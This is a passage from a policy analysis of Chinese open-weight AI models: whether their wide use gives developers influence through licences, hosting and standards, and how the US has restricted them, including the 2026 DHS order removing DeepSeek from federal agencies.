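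American developers can also make extraction less rewarding without waiting for Congress. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers could make stolen training data less useful, but customers mistaken for distillers would get worse answers too, probably without knowing why.

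## Does wide use of a model give its developer influence?

Chinese developers give away many of their models, and American officials suspect that Beijing expects something in return. Wide use brings a developer some influence, mostly over what its users do next. Developers can plausibly earn money from hosting companies and from customers who want the newest version. There is only weak evidence that wide use gives them influence over technical standards, and even weaker evidence that it gives them influence over other governments.

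A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its usual power over customers. It can't withdraw or change a downloaded copy, or see what people ask that copy. It also can't count its users because, as Meinhardt and colleagues explain, no central source records where people run open models. Apart from any political slant in the weights, the developer's influence has to come from something users still need from it, or from the way a popular model shapes the tools, research and hardware around it.

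### New versions and licence terms

Users need new versions of a model because its knowledge stops when its training ends. A programming assistant, for example, gradually becomes outdated as software changes. Users can keep their old copy, but the model's developer decides whether to release the next version and on what terms. Alibaba used this power when it offered one of its newer models, Qwen 3.6-Plus, only through an API. Taipei Times (2026) reported in April that Alibaba's shift away from open release worried developers because so many of them build on Qwen.

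Competition limits this power. A company that wanted a better model than its old Qwen one could have switched to Kimi K3 in July or GLM-5.3 in August, so a developer that is alone in holding back its best models mainly loses users. The Chinese government would have more leverage if it held back every leading model at once, and it has reportedly considered limiting foreign access. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, argues that Beijing could coordinate five to eight developers, though not hundreds, and that the market is shrinking towards that smaller number.

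The effect of such a cut-off would depend on what they call the compensation delay, the time developers elsewhere would need to publish equally good models. If the delay were a few months, China would lose users and gain little. A delay of 12 to 18 months would give it real bargaining power, especially over developing countries that had built on its models.

Licences give developers a more immediate hold. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) only required the largest commercial products to display the model's name. The K3 licence goes further, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out, and makes large businesses that sell access to models sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The threshold is $20 million in annual revenue, which Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. MiniMax's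 M2.7 has a stricter licence that bars commercial use without written permission, as the blog Old Zhang's AI Learning explains in *Is the Era of Commercial‑Ready Chinese Open‑Source LLMs Ending?*

| Model | Main condition | Who has to deal with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Very large products must display the model's name | Nobody, if they comply |
| Kimi K3 | Large model-hosting businesses need a separate agreement | Most cloud platforms that resell models |
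| MiniMax M2.7 | Commercial use needs written permission | Every business user |
| Qwen 3.6-Plus | Alibaba has not published the weights | Every user |

The K3 condition matters because few companies will want to run a 1.56-terabyte model themselves, and most of the hosts they could rent from now need Moonshot's agreement. Moonshot could ask a host for a share of its revenue or refuse it permission. But the condition doesn't cover a company that runs K3 only for itself, and it doesn't change the terms on copies of earlier models. If a host ignores the licence, Moonshot can't switch off the host's copy and would have to sue, probably in a foreign court.

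### Hosting, tools and chips

A developer that owns a cloud business can earn money from a free model by renting out the computers that run it. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said this is how the company benefits from open source. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the quarter to September 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of that growth to developers who build on free Qwen models and pay Alibaba for computing. The growth figure doesn't show how many of those customers were outside China or how easily they could leave. Some companies also use Qwen without paying Alibaba, including Airbnb.

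Companies without a large cloud have less to sell. Tsai said that "pure-play model developers" struggle to make money from open source. That may explain why Moonshot now wants agreements with the companies that host its models.

A popular model can also gain an advantage from the software around it. Toolmakers support it early, and companies write instructions and tests that suit how it behaves. In *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development* (2025), Wu Yanjun, a deputy director of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute, describes how quickly this happened with DeepSeek. He credits standard interfaces, which let programs such as Ollama and vLLM run the model and let chat applications connect to it. These interfaces also weaken DeepSeek's advantage, because they make it easier for companies to switch to a rival model.

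Open weights also help Chinese chipmakers. According to Wu, companies that compete with Nvidia could not adapt OpenAI's closed models to their hardware, so they had to imitate Nvidia's instructions. When DeepSeek published its weights and code, Huawei, Cambricon and others adapted the model to their chips. A foreign buyer that wants to run Chinese models might then consider Chinese hardware too.

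So far this has mainly helped China at home. DeepSeek's engineers relied on PTX, a low-level language in Nvidia's CUDA software. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that Huawei's Ascend chips run models at about 60% of the speed of Nvidia's H100. The weights also run on Nvidia chips, so a Chinese model that becomes popular abroad can increase sales of American hardware.

### Habits, research and users' improvements

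Engineers who have worked with Qwen for a year know its strengths and failures, which plausibly gives them a reason to choose it again. The evidence for this is indirect, mainly the large number of models people have made from Qwen. But much of an engineer's skill carries over to other models, because preparing training examples and checking results is similar work for any of them.

Researchers build more of their smaller, fine-tuned models on Qwen than on any other family, according to the Taipei Times. When a laboratory develops a training method on Qwen, Alibaba gets a method that already works on its model, and it does not have to pay for the research. Other laboratories then have a reason to use Qwen, to compare results. But if the laboratory publishes its method, Google and Meta can use it too. Chinese developers' ideas spread in the same way. DeepSeek popularised large mixture-of-experts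 models among open developers, and Luong notes that this design is now standard for leading models.

It is less clear how much a developer learns from its users. Wu argues that users of popular software test it and contribute improvements, which attract more users. He says DeepSeek attracted more than a million developers within six months, and that they contributed code and tools.

Kotasthane and colleagues cite an August 2025 interview in which Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, discussed Kimi K2 and described more modest benefits. He said that open release does not help improve the base model but can help find customers, such as a startup that trains a specialised legal agent on K2. This is strong counter-evidence, because Moonshot would have good reason to advertise such improvements. Users who run models privately contribute even less. Airbnb's support records may help it improve its own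 versions of Qwen, but self-hosting gives Alibaba no access to them.

### The argument of "Two Loops"

Luong's *Two Loops*, the staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, combines several of these channels into a larger argument. It runs as follows:

1. Chinese developers publish capable models with permissive licences and charge little for access, so many people adopt them.
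2. Users and rival developers adapt the models and share the results. Chinese companies can build on each other's work instead of paying for everything themselves, and their better models attract more users. This is the digital loop.
3. Cheap models also let Chinese factories, logistics companies and robot makers use AI widely. Their operations generate data that nobody could collect from the internet, and the data help improve the models. This is the physical loop.
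4. Small models connect the loops. A factory that inspects parts doesn't need the most powerful AI. It can fine-tune a small open model on pictures from its own production line and run it on modest hardware.
5. American export controls restrict the advanced chips used to train the largest models, but they hardly affect this cycle of small models and factory data. China can therefore build an industrial advantage even if its best models remain behind.

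There is good evidence for part of the digital loop. DeepSeek built a reasoning model on Alibaba's Qwen and claimed that it outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini, and ByteDance adapted Qwen to caption videos. Openness also helps new companies attract investors, and Luong cites MiniMax, whose share price doubled on its first day of trading in Hong Kong. Companies outside China also benefit from this openness, as Anysphere did when it built Composer 2 on Kimi.

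The evidence for the physical loop is weaker. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI used data from high-definition cameras to improve quality inspection, cutting equipment repair rates by 20% and saving more than a million yuan (about $140,000) a year. The example shows that AI can help a factory, but not that the factory's data went back to a model developer and improved the next release. A manufacturer may want to keep such data from competitors. Luong also acknowledges obstacles to sharing data in China, including strict rules on personal information. In April 2025 Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie described the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered".

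The physical loop, if it works, depends on China's industrial strength rather than on foreign users. A factory in Guangdong could run Qwen even if no American had ever downloaded it, so a rule that made Airbnb give up Qwen would not stop the loop. Foreign users matter to the digital loop only to the extent that they share improvements or attract others to the model.

Luong also gives evidence that downloads of Chinese models have not yet made Chinese applications popular. American models received 93% of visits to leading chatbot sites worldwide in August 2025. In December, ChatGPT had 5.7 billion visits and DeepSeek had 451 million. These figures exclude Chinese models used inside other products, such as Airbnb's assistant, but in those cases the model's developer has no direct relationship with the customer.

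### House Finding 4 and the Chinese documents

Luong leaves open whether China chose openness as a strategy or adopted it because chips were scarce. The House committees, in their fourth finding, call open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They add that state policy and capital support this strategy and that "the monetization phase has begun". There is strong evidence of state support but much weaker evidence of a plan to create dependence.

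The chairmen write in their foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, that China's central government, the State Council, has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The phrase closely matches wording in the State Council's August 2025 policy document, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, which tells officials to develop "internationally influential open-source projects and development tools". The document also encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work.

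Elsewhere the policy describes AI as an international public good and promises to help developing countries build their abilities. Its passages on open source and global cooperation don't mention making foreign users dependent. This omission proves little, since Beijing would have little reason to announce such an aim. But wanting influential software projects is also normal for a government with a large technology industry.

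The chairmen's foreword quotes unnamed researchers at "a state academy", who describe China's approach as a combination of "low-cost technology exports" and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen interpret this as a way to create lasting dependence. The quotation is good evidence that some researchers at a state institution think about lock-in, but it can't show that Alibaba was instructed to pursue it or that the approach has created lasting dependence.

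Other Chinese writing focuses more on China's own dependence. Wu praises DeepSeek for winning users and building an ecosystem, but warns that Chinese AI relies on American tools. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem*, another Chinese Academy of Sciences paper, that China does not control the open-source ecosystem. Bogusz (2025), in *Otwarty kod, zamknięty system*, an analysis for Poland's Centre for Eastern Studies, likewise describes China's aim as an independent technology ecosystem that can withstand American sanctions. A government can want both independence and influence over others, but only influence requires foreign users.

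The companies have their own commercial reasons for publishing weights. In March 2024, before Moonshot began doing so, Yang said that if he had a leading model, opening it would "very likely be irrational", and that companies that were behind had more reason to open theirs. After Kimi K2, he described openness as a mixture of belief and market strategy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one". Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, says Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share". Kotasthane and colleagues, who collected these statements, find no evidence that the Chinese state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think Beijing may have recognised the usefulness of a movement it did not start.

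State money has made openness easier to afford. The chairmen write that leading developers bear heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Kotasthane and colleagues report that provincial governments pay 20–50% of some companies' cloud costs for training. Luong reports that three regions have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half. These subsidies support the committees' claim about state backing, but China also subsidises solar panels and electric cars, so they don't show that it has a particular plan for AI users abroad.

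The committees cite the new licences as evidence that monetisation has begun. The terms have become stricter, but a company that loses money has an obvious reason to charge for its work. Long and colleagues warned in early 2025 that open models had no sustainable way to make a profit. The new terms also vary more than they probably would under a coordinated policy, which suggests that the companies made their own decisions. Moonshot wants agreements with hosts, MiniMax wants businesses to ask permission, and Alibaba kept a model closed.

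### How hard is it to switch?

Wide use of a model would give its developer influence if users were locked in, meaning that they would find it hard to switch to another model. To replace a base model, a company has to choose a new one, fine-tune it on its own examples, rewrite instructions that relied on how the old model behaved, and test the result. It may also need different servers. Switching costs little for a tool that summarises meetings, but much more for a model that exchanges information with a dozen other systems.

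DoorDash's estimate that it would need six months to replace one embedded model is the best direct evidence of how hard switching can be. The company could move most other uses quickly, so it depends on Chinese models in only a few places. It also uses so many Chinese model families that no single developer is likely to have much power over it. If Beijing cut off all new Chinese models, DoorDash could keep running its existing copies during those six months.

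Larger investments might be harder to abandon. Thomson Reuters built its own model on Qwen at a reported cost of $40 million, according to Yicai Global's *China's Open, Application-Focused AI Framework Is Winning Over Global Enterprises*. Switching to another model would waste the computing used to adapt Qwen, but Thomson Reuters could still reuse its training examples and tests, which are often the hardest parts for a specialist company to produce.

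Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026 shows that even a company that builds its product on AI can change suppliers when the savings are large enough. That should worry Chinese developers too, because customers like Lindy can also leave DeepSeek for a cheaper model.

A leading family of open-weight models may not keep its users, as the case of Meta's Llama suggests. Llama's share of open-weight traffic on OpenRouter fell sharply between January and August 2025. During that period, Meta released two Llama 4 models but withheld the most powerful, Behemoth. By October, models from five Chinese companies had overtaken Meta's on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, chose Qwen instead of Llama as the base for its latest regional model, Digital Today reports.

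Wide use of Llama even helped Meta's competitors. DeepSeek built some of its smaller models on Llama, and Luong writes that Meta reportedly planned to keep its next major model closed partly because it was concerned about Chinese companies learning from Llama. If being the default choice had given Meta a firm hold over developers, it would probably have kept more of them when Llama 4 disappointed.

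Llama's decline shows that an open developer can quickly lose new projects, but it is weaker evidence about companies that have built one model deep into their systems. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, and people still download old Llama models in large numbers, which suggests that some existing products have kept them. The precedent is also limited because Meta never tried to use Llama to put pressure on anyone.

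Kotasthane and colleagues conclude that real lock-in to Chinese models has not yet happened, but they think it could as more companies come to depend on Chinese cloud services. The evidence supports moderate confidence that developers have some influence over users through new versions and hosting licences. But it gives little reason to think that a Chinese developer could make a company that hosts its own copy of a model act against its interests.

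### Where the Huawei and DJI comparison holds

The committees warn that if Chinese models become established, removing them will take several years and cost taxpayers billions, according to Smalley. Their main precedent is the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress eventually paid small carriers to remove. They also cite DJI, the Chinese drone maker, whose cheap products became common among police departments, farmers, surveyors and power grid operators. The US government did not move to restrict new foreign-made drone models until December 2025.

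The comparison explains well how such products spread. In all three cases, buyers chose something cheap that worked, and each had little reason to consider the effect of thousands of others doing the same. A warning alone did not change their minds, because it did not give them an affordable alternative. The committees are also right that a renamed model can be harder to find than a radio on a tower.

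The network equipment case is a much poorer guide to the cost of removal. A carrier replacing a radio has to buy a new one and send a crew to install it. A company can replace a model in software, though it still has to pay engineers to adapt and test the new one. The published evidence from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash doesn't suggest a cost close to the $5 billion that Congress set aside for network equipment. A complete count of embedded models could point to a higher cost, especially if it found many in hospitals or power systems, where testing takes longer.

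A downloaded model also depends less on its supplier than network equipment does. Network equipment needs spare parts and software updates, so a carrier may depend on Huawei for years, while a downloaded model keeps working without either. Kotasthane and colleagues compare models with solar panels, which also keep working whatever the supplier does, but argue that lock-in could be stronger for AI because users want updates and support. That is true of a company that uses a model on Alibaba's cloud. A company with its own copy is closer to the owner of a solar panel, although its model will look outdated much sooner.

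### Influence over technical standards

A country could gain more lasting influence if its models determined how everyone else's AI systems worked. Luong warns that if Chinese models become the usual starting point for developers, China could shape the design, data formats and security of AI far beyond its borders. Just Security's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* similarly argues that whichever country supplies the building blocks will have lasting influence over standards and trust. It concedes that downloads alone do not lead to products or revenue.

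Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher and entrepreneur, set out the most detailed Chinese plan of this kind in his June 2025 essay *China's AI Gambit*. He proposes that China export products with its open-source standards built in, so that anyone who adopts the product adopts the standard, an approach he calls "code-as-standard". He models it on TCP/IP, the rules computers use to communicate over the internet. The US Defense Department made TCP/IP the military standard in 1982 and set 1 January 1983 as the date when computers that did not support it would lose their connection. Government-funded programmers also included it in a freely available operating system, which helped it spread through universities and then the world.

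Computers have to follow the same rules to communicate, so each new user of TCP/IP gave others a reason to adopt it, which made the standard powerful. AI models lack this feature, because a company that runs Qwen can exchange text with a company that runs Claude without either changing its model. The US government could also order its own military and contractors to switch to TCP/IP, whereas China can't order foreign businesses to use its models. Standards matter more in the software that connects models to tools, and a popular Chinese model could influence that software. But a developer that uses unusual formats makes its own model harder to adopt.

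Liu admits that China trails the United States in the reach of its open-source communities and in its influence over standards. Wu claims that DeepSeek has become the de facto standard for language models within China, but he also lists many foreign tools that Chinese developers rely on, including CUDA, from Nvidia, and PyTorch, which Meta created for building and training models. Developers abandoned Meta's Llama models for newer ones but kept using PyTorch.

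Long and colleagues add that Chinese companies have little say in international open-source organisations, and that most of the licences they use come from American institutions. The researchers also worry about GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code, because it has restricted developers in Iran and Syria. A platform can exclude its users, which the publisher of a downloadable file can't do. Both Chinese Academy of Sciences papers date from March 2025, before Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads. But Moonshot still published K3 on Hugging Face, an American company's site, in July 2026. There is good evidence that China wants influence over standards, but so far only weak evidence that its open models have provided it.

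### Influence over other countries' alignment

The Chinese government also uses open models in its diplomacy. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping announced an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. At the same event, several government departments published an action plan covering open-source development, data and access to computing power, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

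A government that builds public services on Chinese models might come to need Chinese engineers, cloud services or early access to new versions, and then hesitate to criticise Beijing. Kotasthane and colleagues think China could encourage this by offering members of the new organisation technical help and computing that others don't get. They expect restrictions on the strongest models, a policy China has not adopted, to begin around late 2028, which would make such privileges more valuable.

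Governments have shown interest in Chinese models, both through the Singapore programme and in Malaysia, which has said it would base its domestic AI ecosystem on DeepSeek, according to Digital Today. But neither Luong nor Just Security gives an example of a government that changed its foreign policy because it used a Chinese model. If a country did move closer to Beijing after adopting DeepSeek, the model might not be the reason. Countries that already have good relations with China are probably more willing to use its technology, and many also depend on Chinese trade and loans.

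Open weights can also make a government less dependent. A ministry that uses an American company's API can lose access if the company or the US government cuts it off. If the ministry has its own copy of Qwen, it can keep using the model without permission from the US or China. Kotasthane and colleagues advise India to use both Chinese and American models, avoid being locked in to either, and develop its own applications and industrial data. Downloadable weights make that advice easier to follow if India has the computers and engineers to run them.

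## What has the United States restricted so far?

The United States has restricted government use of Chinese models, but private companies and individuals can still use them. A July 2026 order removes DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies, Congress has barred it from military and intelligence systems, and several states have banned it from official devices. Most of these measures name only DeepSeek. The July order would not stop an agency from buying a tool built on Qwen, Kimi or GLM.

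### The DeepSeek order

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued the order on 24 July 2026, but his department (DHS) did not make it public until 19 October. It appeared the next day in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, as document 2026-21447. The order binds civilian executive branch agencies but does not apply to their national security systems or to systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026).

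Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, including through lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems immediately or seek an exception. The removal duty extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", so agencies have to know whether the software they buy from American companies was built using DeepSeek.

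The order encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, add controls against data leaks and flag unusual activity until they have finished the removal. Those steps could detect an app that sends data to China, but they would reveal much less about a copy of DeepSeek's weights on an American server.

### How a FASCSA order works

Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which set up a standing procedure for dealing with risky suppliers:

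1. Someone inside or outside the government refers a supplier or product to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a committee of officials from several agencies.
2. The council reviews public and non-public information. A 2021 rule lists factors for it to consider and has it work with the intelligence agencies to assess the threat, National Law Review explains.
3. If the council recommends an order, it notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to object.
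4. One of three officials decides whether to issue the order. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence agencies and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).
5. The supplier can challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

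The government published its first FASCSA order, against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis, in September 2025. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) notes that the order had taken effect on 11 July, more than two months earlier. The order against DeepSeek was not made public for nearly three months. During such delays, suppliers can't check whether their products comply.

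DeepSeek would probably find it hard to win in court. In September 2026 the same appeals court upheld the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain, relying on a broad reading of the 2018 act, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. That case involved a different power in the act, so it is not a direct precedent, but it suggests the judges are reluctant to second-guess the government on supply-chain risk.

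A standard clause in federal contracts, FAR 52.204-30, bars a contractor from supplying a banned product to the government or using one "as part of its performance of the contract", as PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains. The contractor must also keep checking SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders while the contract runs. A consultancy that uses DeepSeek's V4 Flash to draft a report for an agency would break the clause. It probably would not if it used the model only for its own marketing, because that work is not part of the contract.

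The clause number may change because the government is rewriting its procurement rules. OPM, the federal personnel office, has already adopted a version that groups security prohibitions together under new numbers.

Under the DeepSeek order, an agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. It must give a compelling reason, such as harm to a critical function, and list any other safeguards it proposes. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* adds that an agency can use this process to ask for more time. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, approves or rejects each request.

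Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't make clear when the 60 days begin. The deadline was 22 September if they run from 24 July, almost a month before the public knew about the order, or 19 December if they run from publication. The earlier date fits the word "issuance" better. An agency that learned only in October that a supplier had used DeepSeek might therefore have been too late to ask.

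### A Llama model trained on DeepSeek's answers

Suppose a contractor sells an agency a tool that summarises benefit claims. To build it, the contractor had DeepSeek's R1 write 50,000 example summaries and fine-tuned one of Meta's Llama models on them. The tool runs on the agency's servers, never contacts DeepSeek and contains none of DeepSeek's weights. Whether the agency has to remove it depends on the meaning of "developed using DeepSeek implementations", which the published accounts of the order don't define.

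| Possible meaning | Does the order cover the tool? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The product runs a DeepSeek model | No | It runs a Llama model |
| The product contains DeepSeek's weights or a model derived from them | No | Its weights come from Meta's |
| The maker used a DeepSeek model at any stage of development | Yes | R1 wrote the training examples |

The ordinary meaning of "developed using" favours the broadest reading, because the contractor did use R1 to develop the tool. Security is another reason for that reading, since CrowdStrike's tests suggest that a Llama model trained on R1's answers can inherit R1's biases.

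But the broadest reading has no obvious limit. It could cover a payroll program because an engineer once used DeepSeek to fix a line of code, or even American models, since Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron models partly on R1's answers. Officials who wanted only to keep government data from reaching China would have little reason to go that far. The tool's status is therefore unclear, and a cautious agency might refuse to buy it even if DHS never meant to ban it.

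Tracing the tool's origins would also be difficult. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes third-party products as a major tracking challenge. An investigator could try three methods:

- **Compare the weights.** Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a comparison would probably show that the tool came from Llama. It would not show who wrote the training examples.
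- **Question the model.** The tool might call itself DeepSeek or refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square. Either would be a clue, but a model can pick up such habits from ordinary web pages, and 50,000 summaries of benefit claims might leave no such trace.
- **Check the contractor's records.** Training files, invoices and server logs could show that R1 wrote the summaries. This is by far the best evidence, but it exists only if the contractor kept it and is honest about it.

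Even an honest contractor might not know from its records that R1 generated some of its training examples if it had downloaded them from a public collection.

The contractor's safest course would be to ask the agency for a written answer and, if none came, to have another model write the summaries and retrain Llama on them. For a small tool, that might cost less than a legal dispute, but the money would be wasted if DHS meant only products that run DeepSeek's models.

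### The reasons for the order and Beijing's response

The order gives public reasons, although some critics complain that it doesn't, and most of these reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. DHS wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the state broad access to private companies' infrastructure, and that the service collects personal information and may track users. It also cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026) reports a fear that the models could give the Chinese Communist Party "extensive authority" over American government infrastructure, but in Bot Mutiny's longer quotation, the phrase refers to Chinese officials' access to private companies' systems.

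Those reasons don't apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own servers. The only reported reason that clearly does is a warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", which is a possibility rather than a finding. The ban on third-party products is therefore much broader than most of the stated reasons support. Stronger evidence may exist, because Mullin reviewed the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence" before acting. The notice summarises the risks but does not set out all of that material.

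The day after the order became public, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of "overstretching" the concept of national security and promised to protect Chinese companies (Chan, 2026, *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*). DeepSeek did not immediately comment.

China's commerce ministry went further, calling the order discriminatory and national security a pretext, and accusing Washington of ignoring an understanding between the two countries' leaders. It promised "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to China's interests, according to Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. The wording did not commit Beijing to act, which may have been deliberate, since Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen about four weeks later.

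### Military and intelligence restrictions

Mullin has no authority over defence or intelligence systems, but Congress had already legislated on both. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to keep its systems free of AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund DeepSeek grew out of. Another part of the act covers DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The Defense Department rule depends on who developed the AI rather than where it runs, so it probably covers self-hosted weights too.

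News reports often add a Navy ban from January 2025 to this list. Farrell writes that the Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek because of possible security concerns. According to TechSpot, the Navy later clarified that its message reflected existing limits on using any public generative AI, including ChatGPT, for official work. The message is therefore poor evidence that the military had singled out DeepSeek by then.

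The Pentagon also publishes a list of firms it considers Chinese military companies, under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021. Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has not been allowed to sign contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027, it also may not buy their goods and services through other suppliers, with some exceptions. A listing does not ban a company's products in the United States.

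These rules are poorly suited to open-weight models, because someone who downloads free weights signs no contract with the developer. A related law can affect American companies that have never used a Chinese model. It bars the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also represent listed firms, so a software company could lose Pentagon work if its lobbyists represent Tencent, which the Pentagon listed in January 2025. Law360's *New Chinese Lobbying Law Raises Q's For DOD Contractors* reports that contractors are struggling with the law's broad definition of lobbying.

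### A contract clause that goes beyond DeepSeek

A less publicised rule than the DeepSeek order may prove more useful for finding Chinese models in government software. On 19 October 2026, the day the order became public, a new AI contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) took effect. Many other agencies buy through contracts that GSA negotiates. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, agent or other product in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. GSA planned to add the clause to its main purchasing schedule on 6 November.

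The clause defines open-weight models separately from "Fully Open" ones, whose training code and data are also public. Models such as DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi are open-weight.

Wiley's alert also mentions requirements about the origin, ownership and foreign control of some open models and components, but contractors do not have to pass these requirements on to their subcontractors. That could leave a gap, because a contractor may get its model from another company that knows more about the model's origin. The contractor must still make its best efforts to investigate the subcontractors it chooses, and must report a serious breach of the clause within 72 hours.

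The clause does not apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its internal systems. A company that sells office furniture to the government could therefore run its own customer service on Qwen without violating the clause.

### States, departments and Congress

Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Texas Governor Greg Abbott warned of Chinese infiltration through "data-harvesting AI", and New York Governor Kathy Hochul cited surveillance and censorship. Virginia's order covers devices the state owns or leases and networks it owns or maintains. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*, the order cites studies that found unencrypted data transmission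 and weak protection against jailbreaks.

Governors wrote these bans when most people knew DeepSeek as a phone app. New York's ban, for instance, refers to DeepSeek's "application", a word that probably doesn't cover an American company's program that runs DeepSeek's weights under another name. The bans may also have changed since. Virginia has had a new governor since January 2026, and a governor can withdraw a predecessor's order, so suppliers should check the current rules.

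The US Commerce Department also banned DeepSeek from its devices in 2025. The DHS order applies to civilian agencies, including Commerce, so it now covers everything in the department's ban and more.

The DHS order does not bind Congress, which sets the rules for its own staff. In January 2025 the chief administrative officer of the House of Representatives told staff that DeepSeek was not authorised for official use. House administrators can reverse such decisions without a vote. They banned Microsoft's Copilot assistant in April 2024 over fears about where congressional data might go, but TechSpot reports that the House announced a Copilot rollout, with added protections, in September 2025.

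| Measure | Authority | Who must comply | Does it reach self-hosted weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek order, July 2026 | 2018 supply-chain act | Federal civilian agencies and their contractors | Yes, and some products made with DeepSeek, though how many is unclear |
| Military and intelligence bans on DeepSeek | Defence authorisation act, December 2025 | Defense Department and intelligence agencies | Probably, at least in the Defense Department |
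| List of Chinese military companies | Defence authorisation acts | The Pentagon and companies that sell to it | Not a free download by itself |
| GSA's AI clause, October 2026 | Federal contract terms | Companies that sell AI products through contracts containing the clause | It can, if the product handles government data |
| Texas, New York and Virginia bans, early 2025 | Governors | State agencies and employees | Unclear, since they focus on DeepSeek's app |
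| House notice, January 2025 | Chief administrative officer | House staff | Unclear |

### What remains lawful

The DeepSeek order does not stop private businesses or individuals in the United States from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), and Udinmwen confirmed on 23 October that it does not affect private computers or personal use. Americans can therefore still use DeepSeek's app, pay for its API or run its weights at home. Airbnb can keep using Qwen, and DoorDash can keep its 25 Chinese model families. The administration had also held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, according to a June report summarised in OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*.

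The order could still affect private customers. A software company that sells the same product to agencies and businesses may not want to maintain two versions, and removing DeepSeek for everyone would be the easiest way to keep its government customers. It could replace DeepSeek with an American model, but the order would also allow Qwen or Kimi. That may be why, four months after Mullin signed the order, the House committees recommended keeping all Chinese models out of federal contract work.

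## Could Washington stop private companies from using Chinese models?

Washington could stop most large companies from using Chinese models by banning the models outright, because companies with lawyers and auditors usually obey clear rules. It could not delete the copies people have already downloaded, and it would struggle to find Chinese models inside renamed products. The best-known measure, adding a developer to the Entity List, does not make it illegal to use that developer's models. A ban would require a new law or the use of a Commerce Department power that no court has applied to a free download, and either would face a serious constitutional challenge.

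### The options

The Trump administration considered four kinds of limits in 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Members of Congress and CNAS, a Washington think tank, have proposed others. The table lists the measures from strongest to weakest.

| Measure | Legal authority | What it would reach | Enforcement | Who proposed or considered it |
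|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Emergency powers over foreign technology, or a new law | Potentially any use, including self-hosting | Demands for records, fines, prosecution | Senator Josh Hawley; Commerce Department (draft rules, 2025) |
| Entity listing | Export control law | What Americans send to the developer | Export licences, fines, prosecution | Commerce Department (2025); Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (2026) |
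| Conditions on contractors and critical infrastructure | Procurement law, industry rules or a new law | Government suppliers and operators of services such as power grids | Certificates, audits, loss of contracts | House committees |
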